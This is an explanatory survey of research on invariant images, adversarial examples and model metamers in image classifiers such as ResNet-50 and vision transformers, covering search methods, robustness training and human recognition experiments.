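# What image classifiers rely on, tested with generated images they cannot tell apart

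## What does it mean for a classifier to treat two different images as the same?

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one class from a fixed list, such as "goose" or "Scottish terrier". Nearly all current classifiers are neural networks, which learn from labelled examples instead of following hand-written rules. A network can agree with people on most ordinary photographs and still disagree sharply with them on pictures designed to expose their differences. For instance, a researcher can alter a photograph of a goose until people see a dog, while the network still outputs "goose" as confidently as before.

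The altered picture is an invariant image, meaning that it differs from a reference image (here the goose photograph) but gets the same, or nearly the same, response from the network. Researchers disagree about what can be learned from such pictures. The network may never have used the features by which people recognise a dog, and may have relied instead on cues that happen to accompany the label. But some of the picture's oddity may come from the search procedure that produced it.

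### From pixels to a label

A network receives a picture as a list of numbers. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) represents a grey-scale picture of h by w pixels as hw numbers between 0 and 1, and a colour picture as 3hw numbers, one each for the red, green and blue of every pixel. The network passes these numbers through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by weights, adds fixed offsets and applies a simple non-linear function, most often one that replaces every negative number with zero. The layer's outputs are called its activations.

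The last layer outputs one raw score per class, called a logit, which can be positive or negative. The softmax function converts the logits z₁, …, zₘ into probabilities, pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ), which are positive and sum to one. The network chooses the class with the highest probability, and that probability is called its confidence. Training adjusts the network's weights to lower a loss over many labelled pictures. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gives the correct class.

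Much of the work on invariant images uses ImageNet. In *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014) describe how they gathered photographs from Flickr and other search engines and had online workers check them against 1,000 categories. The categories come from WordNet, a database that arranges English words in a hierarchy of concepts, and include "goose", "meerkat", "cleaver" and "academic gown". The 2012 edition has 1,431,167 photographs, about 1.3 million of them for training. For classification, each photograph has exactly one label. A "goose" label doesn't identify which pixels show the goose, so a network can lower its loss by using any pattern that tends to appear with that label. Simpler experiments use MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits, or CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes.

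Two designs dominate the experiments. A convolutional network, such as the ResNet-50 that recurs throughout this literature, slides small filters across the picture, so an activation in an early layer depends only on a small neighbourhood of pixels, and deeper activations depend on progressively larger ones. Because the same filter runs at every position, when an object moves, its activations move too, which gives the network some built-in tolerance to the object's position. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the vision transformer, which cuts the picture into square patches, converts each patch into a vector, adds a code for its position and lets every patch exchange information with every other patch from the first layer on. At the start of training, the position codes contain no information about which patches are adjacent, so the network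 must learn this from data, along with tolerance to an object's position. When trained on ImageNet alone, the paper's transformers were a few percentage points less accurate than convolutional networks of comparable size, and they caught up or pulled ahead only after training on 14 to 300 million pictures.

### When sameness becomes a fault

A classifier should be invariant to some changes in an image. A goose is still a goose when it moves to the left of the frame, and *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives this kind of shift as an example of a change that a decision rule should ignore. Some invariance is also unavoidable. AlexNet, an early ImageNet network, takes colour images of 227 by 227 pixels, which is 154,587 numbers, and reduces them to 1,000 logits. No continuous function can do that without giving some different images identical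 scores. A classifier should therefore be judged by how such images look, not by whether they exist.

Human vision has the same property. Two lights with quite different mixtures of wavelengths look identical if they excite the eye's three types of cone cell equally, and such lights are called metamers. The word now covers any physically different inputs that a given system processes as equivalent. *MAME*, a paper on finding metamers with the help of feedback from human observers, uses it in this sense. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) applied the idea to neural networks in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*. A model metamer is an image that an optimiser has adjusted until the network's activations at a chosen layer match those for a reference image.

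Although people cannot notice their own metamers, they can inspect a network's. If a network's metamer of a goose photo still shows a goose, perhaps shifted or in different light, the network has discarded something harmless. If it shows a dog, the network has discarded what people use to tell the two classes apart. Geirhos and colleagues call this excessive invariance, and argue that modern networks can be invariant to almost every feature that people would rely on.

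Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, made the idea exact by specifying which response stays fixed. Write Fᵢ(x) for the activations at layer i when the input is x, F(x) for the logits and D(x) for the chosen class. For a reference image x they define three sets of images x′, which they call pre-images:

- the layer pre-image, where Fᵢ(x′) = Fᵢ(x);
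- the logit pre-image, where F(x′) = F(x);
- the chosen-class pre-image, where D(x′) = D(x).

Each set lies inside the next, because the network computes the logits from the layer's activations and the class from the logits. Images that agree at the layer must therefore agree at every later step, but images with the same chosen class may have quite different logits. This makes some matches much stronger evidence than others. A classifier with 1,000 classes assigns every possible picture, even television static, to one of them, so it is not very surprising when two unlike pictures share a class. It is more surprising when they agree on all 1,000 logits, because the network then has no information left that could separate them.

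Other papers require less of the network's response to match. *Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models* (Balasubramanian, Sriramanan and colleagues, 2023) uses the level set, which is all the images to which a network gives the same probability for a given class. Two images may both score 0.9 for "goose" while the remaining 0.1 goes to different classes. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (Tausani, Muratore and colleagues, 2025) fixes only the activation of a single unit. For ordinary networks, the search procedures also find only approximate matches, so a claim that a network treats two images as the same must specify which response matches and within what tolerance.

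### Two kinds of adversarial example

A better-known mismatch is that networks can assign different classes to two images that look the same to people. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) looked for the smallest change r to a picture x that would make a network assign x + r to a wrong class of their choosing. For every network they studied and every picture they tried, they found a change that was hard to see. In one batch, the network classified every altered photograph as "ostrich". They called these altered pictures adversarial examples, and found that a fairly large share of them also misled networks trained from scratch on different data.

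To put both mismatches in one framework, Jacobsen and colleagues add an oracle, o(x), which gives the correct label. In practice, this is the label that human observers agree on. For example, in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020), Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues asked a group of people to label altered digits and required more than 70% of the group to agree. Let x be a reference image that the network classifies correctly, and x′ an altered version of it.

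- x′ is a sensitivity-based adversarial example if o(x′) = o(x) but D(x′) ≠ D(x). People see the same object and the network's answer changes. (Jacobsen and colleagues say "perturbation-based".)
- x′ is an invariance-based adversarial example if o(x′) ≠ o(x) but G(x′) = G(x), where G stands for a layer's activations, the logits or the chosen class. People see a different object and the network's response does not move.

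The same picture can meet both definitions. Balasubramanian and colleagues started with a photograph of a goose and altered it step by step towards a photograph of a Scottish terrier. The final image looks like the terrier, but a standard ResNet-50 labels it "goose" with very high confidence. Relative to the goose photograph, it is an invariance-based adversarial example, because people's label has changed and the network's has not. It is also a sensitivity-based adversarial example relative to the terrier photograph, because people give both images the same label and the network does not, assuming, as the definition requires, that the network labels the terrier photograph correctly.

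Jacobsen and colleagues state this as a general rule: with no limit on the size of the change, the two kinds of adversarial example yield the same inputs and differ only in which picture each input is compared with. That choice of comparison affects how we interpret the network's behavior. Comparing the picture with the goose suggests that nothing doglike affects the network's output, while comparing it with the terrier suggests that some faint residue, too weak for people to notice, affects the output more than the visible dog does. We cannot tell from the picture alone which account is right.

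Locally, though, the two searches head in different directions. The gradient of the network's confidence with respect to the pixels points the way in which confidence rises fastest, and a large class of attacks steps along that line. Balasubramanian and colleagues note that any path γ(t) on which the confidence g stays constant satisfies

d/dt g(γ(t)) = ⟨∇g(γ(t)), γ′(t)⟩ = 0,

so each step of such a path is at right angles to the gradient. In a picture made of d numbers, that leaves d − 1 independent directions in which a small step barely affects confidence. Tausani and colleagues exploit the symmetry by running both searches with one algorithm and swapping which quantity it changes and which it holds still.

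Tramèr and colleagues tighten the definition of an invariance-based example in two ways. They require the altered image to lie within a set distance of the reference image. Without that limit the task is trivial, because any other digit that the network misreads as an 8 could be paired with a handwritten 8. They also require that people can name the new class.

Some earlier, much-discussed images do not meet that last requirement. *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2014) evolved images by mutating them at random and keeping those that raised a network's confidence in some class. Some of the resulting images reached over 99% confidence even though people could not recognise them. The method easily fooled digit classifiers, but the results on AlexNet were more mixed than the paper's title suggests. Images resembling static passed 99% for only 45 of the 1,000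 classes, while images from a generator of regular patterns reached a median confidence of 88.11%. Many of the patterns contained a fragment of the class, such as red stitching on white for "baseball". These images are evidence that a network can accept a part or a pattern without the object, but they do not show whether it would also overlook a different object that anyone could name.

### How large a change, and training against it

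Researchers usually keep sensitivity-based examples honest by limiting the size of the change. Carlini and Wagner list the three common measures:

- L0 counts the pixels that differ.
- L2 is ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared differences.
- L∞ is the largest change to any single value.

None of these distance measures matches human judgements of similarity perfectly, as Carlini and Wagner point out, and Tramèr and colleagues show that the mismatch can be large. Changing 20 pixels turns one handwritten 3 into a 5. On ImageNet, an alteration with an L2 size of 19 replaces a goldfinch with a pineapple, while random noise of the same size leaves the goldfinch in the picture. There is no easy fix, because a distance that always placed pictures of the same class closer together than pictures of different classes would already solve the classification task.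 One could label any picture by its nearest labelled neighbour.

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, built a size limit into training itself. If S is the set of allowed changes, θ the network's weights and L the loss, adversarial training seeks

min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ],

where E is the average over pictures x with labels y. The inner maximisation finds, for each picture, the allowed change that causes the most error. The outer minimisation adjusts the weights to do well in spite of it. Because the exact maximum is out of reach, Mądry and colleagues approximate it with repeated small steps in the direction that raises the loss, pulling the picture back inside the limit after each step. A robust network is one that has gone through this procedure; a standard network has had ordinary training.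 The formula keeps the old label y for every change in S. If S is generous enough to include the 20 pixels that turn a 3 into a 5, the training rewards the network for continuing to answer "3".

### Shortcuts and non-robust features

A network that ignores what people look at may get its accuracy from a shortcut, a cue that predicts the label in the training data but does not define the class. Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to tell stars from moons, using pictures in which the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right. It did well on new pictures with the same arrangement. When they broke the link between position and class, its accuracy fell to chance, because it had learned the position of the shape instead of the shape itself. Networks make the same kind of mistake with photographs when they recognise cows on grass but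 not at the beach. Ordinary test accuracy cannot reveal such a shortcut, because the test pictures come from the same source as the training pictures and share the coincidence.

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, propose non-robust features as a less obvious candidate. They define a feature as any function f that turns a picture into a number, such as a measure of how furry it is. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label, E[y·f(x)] ≥ ρ for some ρ > 0. It is robustly useful if it still correlates with the label after the worst allowed change δ to each picture, E[min over δ of y·f(x + δ)] ≥ γ for some γ > 0. A non-robust feature is useful but not robustly useful, so it predicts the label on ordinary test data, but a very small change to the picture can reverse its prediction.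 Ilyas and colleagues attribute adversarial examples to these features but allow for other causes. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) separates out "adversarial bugs", which exploit blind spots in one particular set of weights.

Shortcuts and non-robust features overlap but are not the same. Grass behind a cow is a shortcut, but it is fairly robust because no imperceptible change to the image can remove it. A faint texture might be non-robust and still appear in every photograph of a class, including those outside the training set, in which case it is not an accident of the training set. An invariant image directly shows only what can change without affecting the network's response. Identifying what stayed the same, such as the grass or the texture, takes further experiments.

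## Can a picture be turned into another without moving the classifier's output?

To build an invariant image on purpose, a researcher usually starts with two pictures: the reference image and a target image, which supplies the new appearance. In the goose example, the terrier photograph was the target. (The literature is inconsistent here: some papers use "source" for the reference image and others use it for the target.)

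### Running a network backwards

An ordinary network loses information at many points on the way to its logits, for instance wherever it replaces negative numbers with zero, so it is hard to work out which other pictures would give the same logits. Jacobsen and colleagues avoided this problem with a network that loses no information until the very end. Their "fully invertible RevNet" turns a picture of d numbers into d output numbers through a chain of steps, each with an exact inverse. A typical step splits the numbers into two halves, a and b, and replaces b with b + m(a), where m can be any small network. The step leaves a unchanged, so m(a) can be computed again and subtracted to recover b.

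Of the d outputs, one per class serves as a logit. The classifier makes no use of the others, which the paper calls nuisance variables. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels, for example, would give 1,000 logits and 149,528 nuisance variables. Write z_s for the logits and z_n for the nuisance variables. Metameric sampling then takes three steps:

1. Run the reference image forwards and keep its logits, z_s.
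2. Run the target image forwards and keep its nuisance variables, z̃_n.
3. Join the two and run the network backwards to get a new picture, x_met = F⁻¹(z_s, z̃_n).

The new picture has exactly the reference image's logits, and computing it takes a single backward pass. The procedure does not guarantee anything about how the picture looks. If the logits and the nuisance variables were statistically independent, so that P(z_s, z_n) = P(z_s)P(z_n), the recombined picture would look as natural as an ordinary one. If the network had sorted its information well, the picture should also show the reference image's object in the target's pose and setting.

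Jacobsen and colleagues first tried this on an artificial task where a formula gives the right answer. The network must classify points in 100 dimensions by whether they lie on a sphere of radius 1 or one of radius 10, so only the distance from the centre matters. After training on 500,000 points, the network made no errors on another 100,000. Yet in the plane through a point and its metamer, one could move from the inner sphere to the outer one without changing the network's prediction. A second classifier, given only the nuisance variables, also reached 100% accuracy and did not fail in that plane. These variables, which the first classifier did not use, still contained the information needed to determine the radius.

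A simpler classifier shows how a model can fail this way and still have perfect accuracy. Suppose it measures a point's distance from the centre using only 99 of the 100 coordinates, and answers "outer" when the result exceeds 5.5. For a random point on the outer sphere, the missing coordinate is typically about 1 in size, and the classifier is wrong only if that coordinate exceeds about 8.35, which practically never happens. Jacobsen and colleagues confirmed that a classifier of this kind can score perfectly on the spheres. But increasing the ignored coordinate of an inner point can move it to the outer sphere while the answer remains "inner". Jacobsen and colleagues also cite earlier work in which trained networks ignored up to 60% of the meaningful dimensions of this task with almost perfect accuracy.

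For both handwritten digits and ImageNet photographs, the nuisance variables almost entirely determined what the new picture looked like. A picture with one digit's logits and another digit's nuisance variables looked like the second digit. When Jacobsen and colleagues kept the first digit's logits fixed and gradually changed its nuisance variables to the second's, the first digit turned into the second. A separate classifier trained on the digits' nuisance variables misclassified 0.34% of test digits, compared with 0.39% for the logits, so the nuisance variables identified the digit at least as well as the logits did. Jacobsen and colleagues propose a training loss that penalises class information in the nuisance variables. The ImageNet composites looked close to natural photographs, apart from occasional coloured blotches, and the classifier gave each one exactly the same probabilities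 for all 1,000 classes as the image that supplied its logits.

The invertible network's first answer was wrong on 29.5% of ImageNet's validation photographs. This error rate is comparable to those of the ordinary networks VGG19 (28.7%) and ResNet18 (30.4%), but clearly worse than ResNet-50's (24.7%). The invertible network was therefore a competent classifier but not a leading one, even by the standards of 2018, and the result needed to be checked on a network that wasn't designed to be invertible.

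### Matching the response of an ordinary network

For that check, Jacobsen and colleagues took a standard ResNet-152. Since it has no inverse, they searched for matching pictures by gradient descent, changing the pixels of a picture x̃ to reduce the average squared difference between its logits and those of the reference image x:

L = (1/1000) Σₖ (G(x)ₖ − G(x̃)ₖ)²,

where G gives the 1,000 logits. The search ran for 3,000 steps and put no limit on how far the picture could change. It again produced pictures that looked like the target and had nearly the reference image's logits. The match is only approximate, and it costs thousands of passes through the network instead of one, but the failure is the same.

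This search is a variant of an older attack. Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2016), in *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*, matched activations at a hidden layer and kept the picture within a strict limit. If φₖ gives the activations at layer k, they looked for the picture I that minimises

‖φₖ(I) − φₖ(I_ref)‖², subject to ‖I − I_target‖∞ < δ.

They usually set δ to 10 brightness levels out of 255, which made the altered image hard to tell from the target image. They called these altered images feature adversaries. One test used 100 random pairs of ImageNet photographs and matched features at a late layer of a network called CaffeNet. CaffeNet gave the altered image the reference image's class in 95 pairs and never gave it the target image's class. Other networks gave it the reference image's class 97% to 100% of the time, even though the search never used a class label.

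Two pictures could get the same label even if their activations differed greatly, so Sabour and colleagues also measured how closely the activations matched. In CaffeNet, 71% of the altered pictures had the same three nearest neighbours among the training images as the reference image. The share was 87% in GoogLeNet. In two further tests, the altered pictures' activations were typical of natural photographs in that neighbourhood, unlike those of many ordinary adversarial examples, which fall in unusual parts of a network's internal space. However, the match held for only one network at a time. Other networks misclassified an average of 54% of the pictures, usually as something other than the reference image's class.

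*Intriguing Equivalence Structures of the Embedding Space of Vision Transformers* (2024) extends the search to transformers. It looks for inputs whose embedding, the vector a transformer uses to summarise a picture, matches that of another chosen picture.

In all of these searches, the picture keeps the target's appearance because the search starts from the target and does not have to go far. A search that requires the picture to look natural can give a very different impression of the same network. *Visualizing Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using Natural Pre-Images* (2015) reports that researchers using this requirement had found the early layers of convolutional networks to be largely invertible, meaning that one can recover much of the original picture from their activations. The paper reconciles this with adversarial results by noting that those results depend on noise that is very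 unlikely to occur in natural images. Whether a picture with a goose's activations looks like a goose therefore depends partly on which pictures the search is allowed to return.

### Walking along a level set

Jacobsen and colleagues needed either a special network or an unrestricted search that revealed only its end point. Balasubramanian and colleagues wanted a connected route through the pictures that an ordinary network scores as confidently as the reference image. Their algorithm, Level Set Traversal, starts at the reference image and walks towards the target. Let x be the current picture and x_t the target. Each step goes as follows:

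1. Take the difference Δ = x_t − x, which points straight at the target.
2. Compute u, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss for the reference image's class with respect to the pixels.
3. Subtract the part of Δ that lies along u, leaving Δ⊥ = Δ − (u·Δ / ‖u‖²) u.
4. Move by ηΔ⊥, with η = 0.01, and add a small correction in the direction that lowers the loss, changing no value by more than ε = 0.002.
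5. Stop if the confidence has fallen more than 0.2 below its starting value. Otherwise repeat, up to 400 times.

The third step keeps the confidence p steady, because a path of constant confidence runs at right angles to the gradient of p, and the gradient of the loss, −log p, lies on the same line. But that rule is exact only for infinitely small steps. For a small but finite step of size s in direction a,

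p(x + sa) = p(x) + s⟨∇p(x), a⟩ + O(s²‖a‖²).

When the step is at right angles to the gradient, the middle term is zero. The remaining change comes from the curvature of p and shrinks with the square of the step's length. Halving the length doubles the number of steps but cuts the error in each to about a quarter, so the total drift roughly halves. The correction in step 4 makes up for the remaining drift.

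Balasubramanian and colleagues applied the algorithm to about 1,000 ImageNet photographs, each with five random targets from other classes. They used LPIPS to measure how close the results came to the targets. LPIPS compares two pictures through a neural network's activations and is meant to follow human judgements better than pixel differences do. Identical pictures score 0. The table gives averages for a ResNet-50 and for DeiT-S, a small vision transformer. The robust networks were trained adversarially against changes of up to 4 brightness levels out of 255.

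| Network | Confidence in the reference image | LPIPS between result and target | Confidence along straight paths | Confidence over triangles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard ResNet-50 | 0.99 | 0.002 | 0.96 | 0.56 |
| Robust ResNet-50 | 0.88 | 0.057 | 0.93 | 0.83 |
| Standard DeiT-S | 0.85 | 0.024 | 0.94 | 0.68 |
| Robust DeiT-S | 0.76 | 0.219 | 0.73 | 0.59 |

For the standard ResNet-50, the results are almost indistinguishable from the targets. A typical pixel value differs by 0.008 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 2 brightness levels out of 255. The robust ResNet-50's results are also close on average, but the largest difference within a picture averages 0.746, and some pictures contain a faint trace of the reference image, such as a terrier in a picture of a meerkat. For the robust DeiT-S, the traces are obvious, though the pictures still look much more like the target than the reference.

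Avoiding the gradient direction barely slows the walk. If step 3 removed nothing, each step would close 1% of the remaining distance, so every 100 steps would reduce the distance to 37% of what it was. The measured distances for the standard ResNet-50 shrink at almost exactly that rate, with root-mean-square differences of 0.141, 0.052 and 0.019 after 100, 200 and 300 steps. The small effect is not very surprising, because the rule forbids only one direction out of 150,528.

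The small correction strongly affects how close the results get to their targets. Without it, the results for the standard ResNet-50 are at an average LPIPS distance of 0.147 from their targets. With a correction limited to 0.0002 per value, about a twentieth of one brightness level, the distance is again 0.002. The correction points along the gradient, as the steps of an ordinary adversarial attack do, so the final picture's "goose" score is partly due to a faint adversarial pattern. The correction can also push the confidence above its starting value. In the table, the standard DeiT-S is more confident along the paths (0.94) than on the reference photographs themselves (0.85). The algorithm therefore explores the set of pictures with at least roughly the starting confidence, which the paper calls a superlevel set.

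Other methods keep the whole output fixed. *Unveiling Transformer Perception by Exploring Input Manifolds* (2024) computes, at each input, a matrix that measures how much a small step in any direction changes the output. Eigenvectors of this matrix with eigenvalue zero are directions in which the output does not change, to a first approximation, and following them gives inputs with the same output. In a vision transformer, some of these directions leave the output exactly unchanged and are the same for every picture. The first layer is a linear map W from image patches to vectors, so if a pattern v satisfies Wv = 0, then W(x + v) = Wx and adding the pattern has no effect on the rest of the network. *Approximate Nullspace Augmented Finetuning for Robust Vision Transformers* (2024) constructs these patterns. They look like noise, so ignoring them is much less troubling than giving a picture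 of a dog the same score as a picture of a goose.

### The shape of a level set

Once a walk is finished, one can draw a straight line from the reference image to the result, with every point on the line a blend of the two pictures. For the standard ResNet-50, the average confidence along these lines is 0.96, so the network still outputs "goose" with high confidence as the goose fades and is replaced by the terrier. A set is star-like if it has a centre from which the straight line to every other point stays inside the set. With the goose photograph as centre, the lines to the near-terrier, the near-meerkat and so on form the arms of a star. Balasubramanian and colleagues suggest there may be as many arms as there are pictures in all the other classes. Each arm ends abruptly, as confidence falls quickly when the line is extended slightly past the result.

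Part of the explanation may be that a network whose only non-linear step is to replace negative numbers with zero is linear in pieces. It divides the space of pictures into regions, within each of which a logit has a constant gradient. To keep the logit constant, a line that crosses n regions must be at right angles to n gradients. This typically leaves d − n directions, where d is the number of values in a picture, and with d above 150,000, many remain. This argument implies that straight paths of constant output exist, but only the experiments show that some of them lead towards a terrier.

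An ordinary targeted attack, which perturbs the terrier photograph until the network classifies it as a goose, does not reveal this structure, even though the resulting image looks much the same. Balasubramanian and colleagues drew straight lines between images made by such attacks and genuine photographs of the target class. Over 1,000 pairs, the median confidence of a standard ResNet-50 was high at both ends and close to zero in between. An attack tests only its end point, so the confidence can fall along the line. Level Set Traversal checks the confidence at every step and also averages its corrections over successive steps, to which the researchers attribute the straight connections. The star is therefore only part of the level set, since successful attack images can have the same confidence as the pictures on the arms even though the straight line from the centre to them leaves the set.

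The triangles in the table test whether the space between two arms also belongs to the set. Each triangle's corners are the reference image and two results, such as the near-terrier and the near-meerkat, and the average covers 66 evenly spaced blends of the three. For the standard ResNet-50, 51% of the blends stay within 0.1 of the starting confidence and 54% stay within 0.3, so most blends either keep nearly all of the network's confidence or lose a large part of it. For the robust ResNet-50, the figures are 79% and 88%.

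Balasubramanian and colleagues conclude that adversarial training makes the ResNet-50 more invariant, even far outside the small changes it was trained on. However, the robust network's walks ended further from their targets, which would make high confidence easier to keep. Their tests with fewer steps suggest that this may not fully explain the difference. After 200 steps, the standard network's results were about as far from their targets (an LPIPS of 0.064) as the robust network's were after 400, but its triangle confidence was 0.70, well below the robust network's 0.83. On CIFAR-10, three robust networks stayed within 0.1 of their starting confidence over more than 99% of the triangles, against 81% for a standard one, although their results were visibly further from the targets. The robust DeiT-S fits the pattern poorly. Its average confidence over the triangles is lower than the standard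 version's, and the share of its triangle that stays within the allowed drop in confidence is slightly larger only when that drop is 0.3 (76% against 73%).

High confidence inside a triangle is also weaker evidence of a fault than high confidence at its corners. "Goose" is plainly wrong at the near-terrier corner, but not at the centre, where the picture is one third goose.

### Sampling pictures that share given logits

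Metameric sampling and Level Set Traversal both need someone to choose a target. Another approach fixes only the logits and lets an image generator fill in the rest, which better shows what typical pictures with those logits look like. In *Understanding Invariance via Feedforward Inversion of Discriminatively Trained Classifiers*, Teterwak, Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained a generator that takes a picture's 1,000 logits and a list of random numbers, and outputs a 64-by-64-pixel picture. A second network, trained alongside it, scored each picture on whether it looked real and whether it fitted the logits. Keeping the logits and redrawing the random numbers produces a set of pictures that should all get the same response from the classifier.

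The members of a family differ much less than a goose and a terrier do, mainly through small changes in pose, shape, size and position. Many are left-right mirror images of each other, but they are rarely upside down. Colours, textures and backgrounds mostly stay the same, so the logits contain much more detail than is needed to determine the label. Families vary more for a standard ResNet-152 than for a robust one. Four people compared reconstructions from the two networks with the original photographs and judged the robust network's to be closer 76.5% of the time.

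This evidence has a weakness. When Teterwak and colleagues passed the generated pictures back through the classifier, the robust network gave them the original class only 54% of the time and the standard one 49.3%, even counting only photographs that the network had classified correctly to begin with. About half of the pictures therefore don't keep even the original's class, so their logits must differ too. The generator also learned from real photographs, in which logits typical of a goose nearly always come from a picture of a goose. It can show what the logits reveal about ordinary pictures, and Jacobsen and colleagues' composites are compatible with that, because a camera would be unlikely to produce them. Reconstruction is much easier from richer internal responses. *Image Reconstruction as a Tool for Feature Analysis* (Allakhverdov, Tarasov and colleagues, 2025) starts from arrays of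 14 × 14 × 768 numbers, exactly as many as in the colour picture itself.

A method from February 2026 tries to combine a natural appearance with an exact match. Ehrlich, Arad and colleagues (2026), in *Surjective Pseudo-Invertible Neural Networks*, built a classifier that discards information block by block, as ordinary ones do, but can always produce an input for any output one asks for. Each block splits its input into x₀ and x₁, computes

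y = x₀ · s(x₁) + t(x₁), with s always positive,

and throws x₁ away. To go backwards, a helper network r guesses the missing part from y, giving x̂₁ = r(y), and the block then solves for the other part, x̂₀ = (y − t(x̂₁)) / s(x̂₁). Whatever the guess, running the block forwards again returns exactly y.

On its own, this gives one picture for each set of logits, and that picture may not look like anything. Ehrlich and colleagues therefore add a diffusion model as a generative prior. The model produces pictures by starting from noise and removing it in many small steps. At each guided step, their sampler moves the model's current estimate of the finished picture towards the required logits while changing as little else as possible, measured in the classifier's coordinates. The diffusion model then continues from the corrected estimate.

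They tested the sampler on celebrity portraits with a classifier that outputs 40 logits, one for each attribute such as "eyeglasses" or "smiling". Over 6,000 samples, the classifier's output matched the required value for 92.5% of the attributes, and an independent classifier agreed on 87.9%. Clear visual features such as eyeglasses and neckties matched almost every time, while arched eyebrows and slightly open mouths matched only about 80% of the time. The samples are mostly plausible portraits with the requested attributes, and their other details vary. The match is imperfect even on the original classifier because the diffusion model keeps altering the picture between corrections. The mathematical guarantee also covers only this purpose-built network, not an existing classifier that it might stand in for.

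For comparison, Ehrlich and colleagues ran an established method that guides the same kind of diffusion model with a classifier's gradient. At its strongest setting, the guiding classifier gave the required output for 92.2% of the attributes, almost the same as before, but the independent classifier agreed on only 73.0%. Much of what produced the required output in the guiding classifier evidently did not do so in the other. Weaker guidance raised the independent classifier's agreement to 83.7%, which narrowed the gap but did not close it.

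The ImageNet results are harder to interpret. An independent network's top five classes overlapped with the required ones by 71.1% for the gradient-guided samples, against 49% for the new method. But the gradient-guided samples did worse on FID, a standard measure of how closely generated pictures resemble real ones (54.0 against 30.65, where lower is better). Ehrlich and colleagues attribute the higher agreement to adversarial patterns, and print samples that are classified as a tench, a kind of fish, without depicting one. They report no test with human observers. If they are right, the patterns must affect different networks in similar ways, because the network that measured the agreement had no part in guiding the samples.

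## Can people recognise the images that a network treats as identical?

Metameric sampling and Level Set Traversal show that a network can fail to detect a terrier when a researcher shows it one. They don't show what an image looks like when only the network's response shapes it. Feather, Durango and colleagues (2019), in *Metamers of neural networks reveal divergence from human perceptual systems*, introduced a test that doesn't steer the image towards a chosen picture. The test changes random noise until the network's activations at one layer match those for a natural photograph, and people then say what they see in the result. In 2023, Feather and colleagues extended the test to dozens of vision networks.

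### Growing a match from noise

Let A be the activations at the chosen layer for the reference image, and A′ the activations for the picture under construction. The search starts from faint noise around mid-grey and uses gradient descent on the pixels to reduce

‖A − A′‖ / ‖A‖,

while the network's weights stay fixed. It runs for 24,000 steps. At first no step may move the picture by more than an L2 distance of 1, and this limit halves every 3,000 steps.

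Feather and colleagues started the search from noise because it favours no class. However, many layers replace negative numbers with zero, and noise leaves many of their units at zero. The gradient there is also zero, so the search cannot use it to activate those units. The researchers therefore used a gradient of 1 for every input, but only at the matched layer.

A match at one layer carries over to all later layers, because each layer computes its activations from the previous layer's. Earlier layers can still differ, and usually do. In networks such as ResNet-50, a match may not carry over, because some connections skip layers. If a block outputs a + m(a), then matching only m(a) leaves a free to differ, and the skip connection passes that difference to later layers. Feather and colleagues therefore matched activations only at points where the branches had rejoined.

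Gradient descent never gives an exact match, so the researchers needed a rule for when a match was good enough. They measured each match with two kinds of correlation and a signal-to-noise ratio, and compared the results with those for a million random pairs of training images. They discarded any metamer that fell within the range of the random pairs on any measure, or that the network assigned to a different category from the reference image. Doing better than random pairs is a lenient standard, but the matches usually exceeded it by a wide margin. They made metamers for 219 layers, and for 209 of these the average rank correlation at the network's final layer was above 0.99. The small differences in match quality explained little or nothing about which metamers people could recognise.

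### Why people name the object

Feather and colleagues asked people to name the object in the generated images. Traditional experiments on metamers instead ask whether people can tell two stimuli apart, which would be too strict a test here. People can easily distinguish two photographs of the same goose in different poses, yet a good goose recogniser might treat them identically. To tell pictures apart, people can use any detail they see, including details irrelevant to the category, whereas most of the networks had learned only to name objects. A network fails the naming test only if people can no longer see the right category in its images. It would then fail the traditional test as well, because people could distinguish an unrecognisable picture from the original photograph.

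The experiments used 400 ImageNet photographs, 25 from each of 16 everyday categories such as "bear", "bicycle", "knife" and "oven". Online participants saw a picture for 300 milliseconds, then a noise pattern for 300 milliseconds, and then clicked on one of 16 category icons. Guessing would be right 6.25% of the time. Each participant saw each photograph only once, either as the original or as a metamer from one layer of one network, so nobody could recognise a metamer by remembering the original. Feather and colleagues ran 12 such experiments, most with 20 to 23 participants, and excluded anyone who misidentified more than one of 16 very easy pictures. In an earlier laboratory version, people named about 89% of the natural photographs correctly, and the online participants did at least as well.

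### What people saw

The first experiment tested AlexNet, VGG-19, ResNet-50, ResNet-101 and CORnet-S, all trained on ImageNet. A second tested five networks trained on larger datasets, including vision transformers and two versions of CLIP, which learns from images paired with text. For all ten networks, metamers from the earliest layers looked much like the original photographs, and people recognised them. Recognition declined with depth and was close to chance at the last layers, and many of the late metamers looked like noise. The networks still classified the metamers as well as they did the photographs.

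Accuracy near chance could have hidden a consistent mistake, such as seeing a dog in every metamer of a cat. Feather and colleagues tested for this with metamers from AlexNet and ResNet-50, repeatedly splitting the participants into two halves and comparing their errors. For the late layers, the halves agreed no more than chance would predict, so people apparently saw no object at all. The late metamers therefore differ from the near-terrier that a ResNet-50 labels "goose". They also don't meet Tramèr and colleagues' strict definition of invariance-based adversarial examples, which requires that people can name a new class. They show that a late layer's activations do not contain enough information to guarantee a recognisable picture, but not that the network would treat a picture of a different object as identical.

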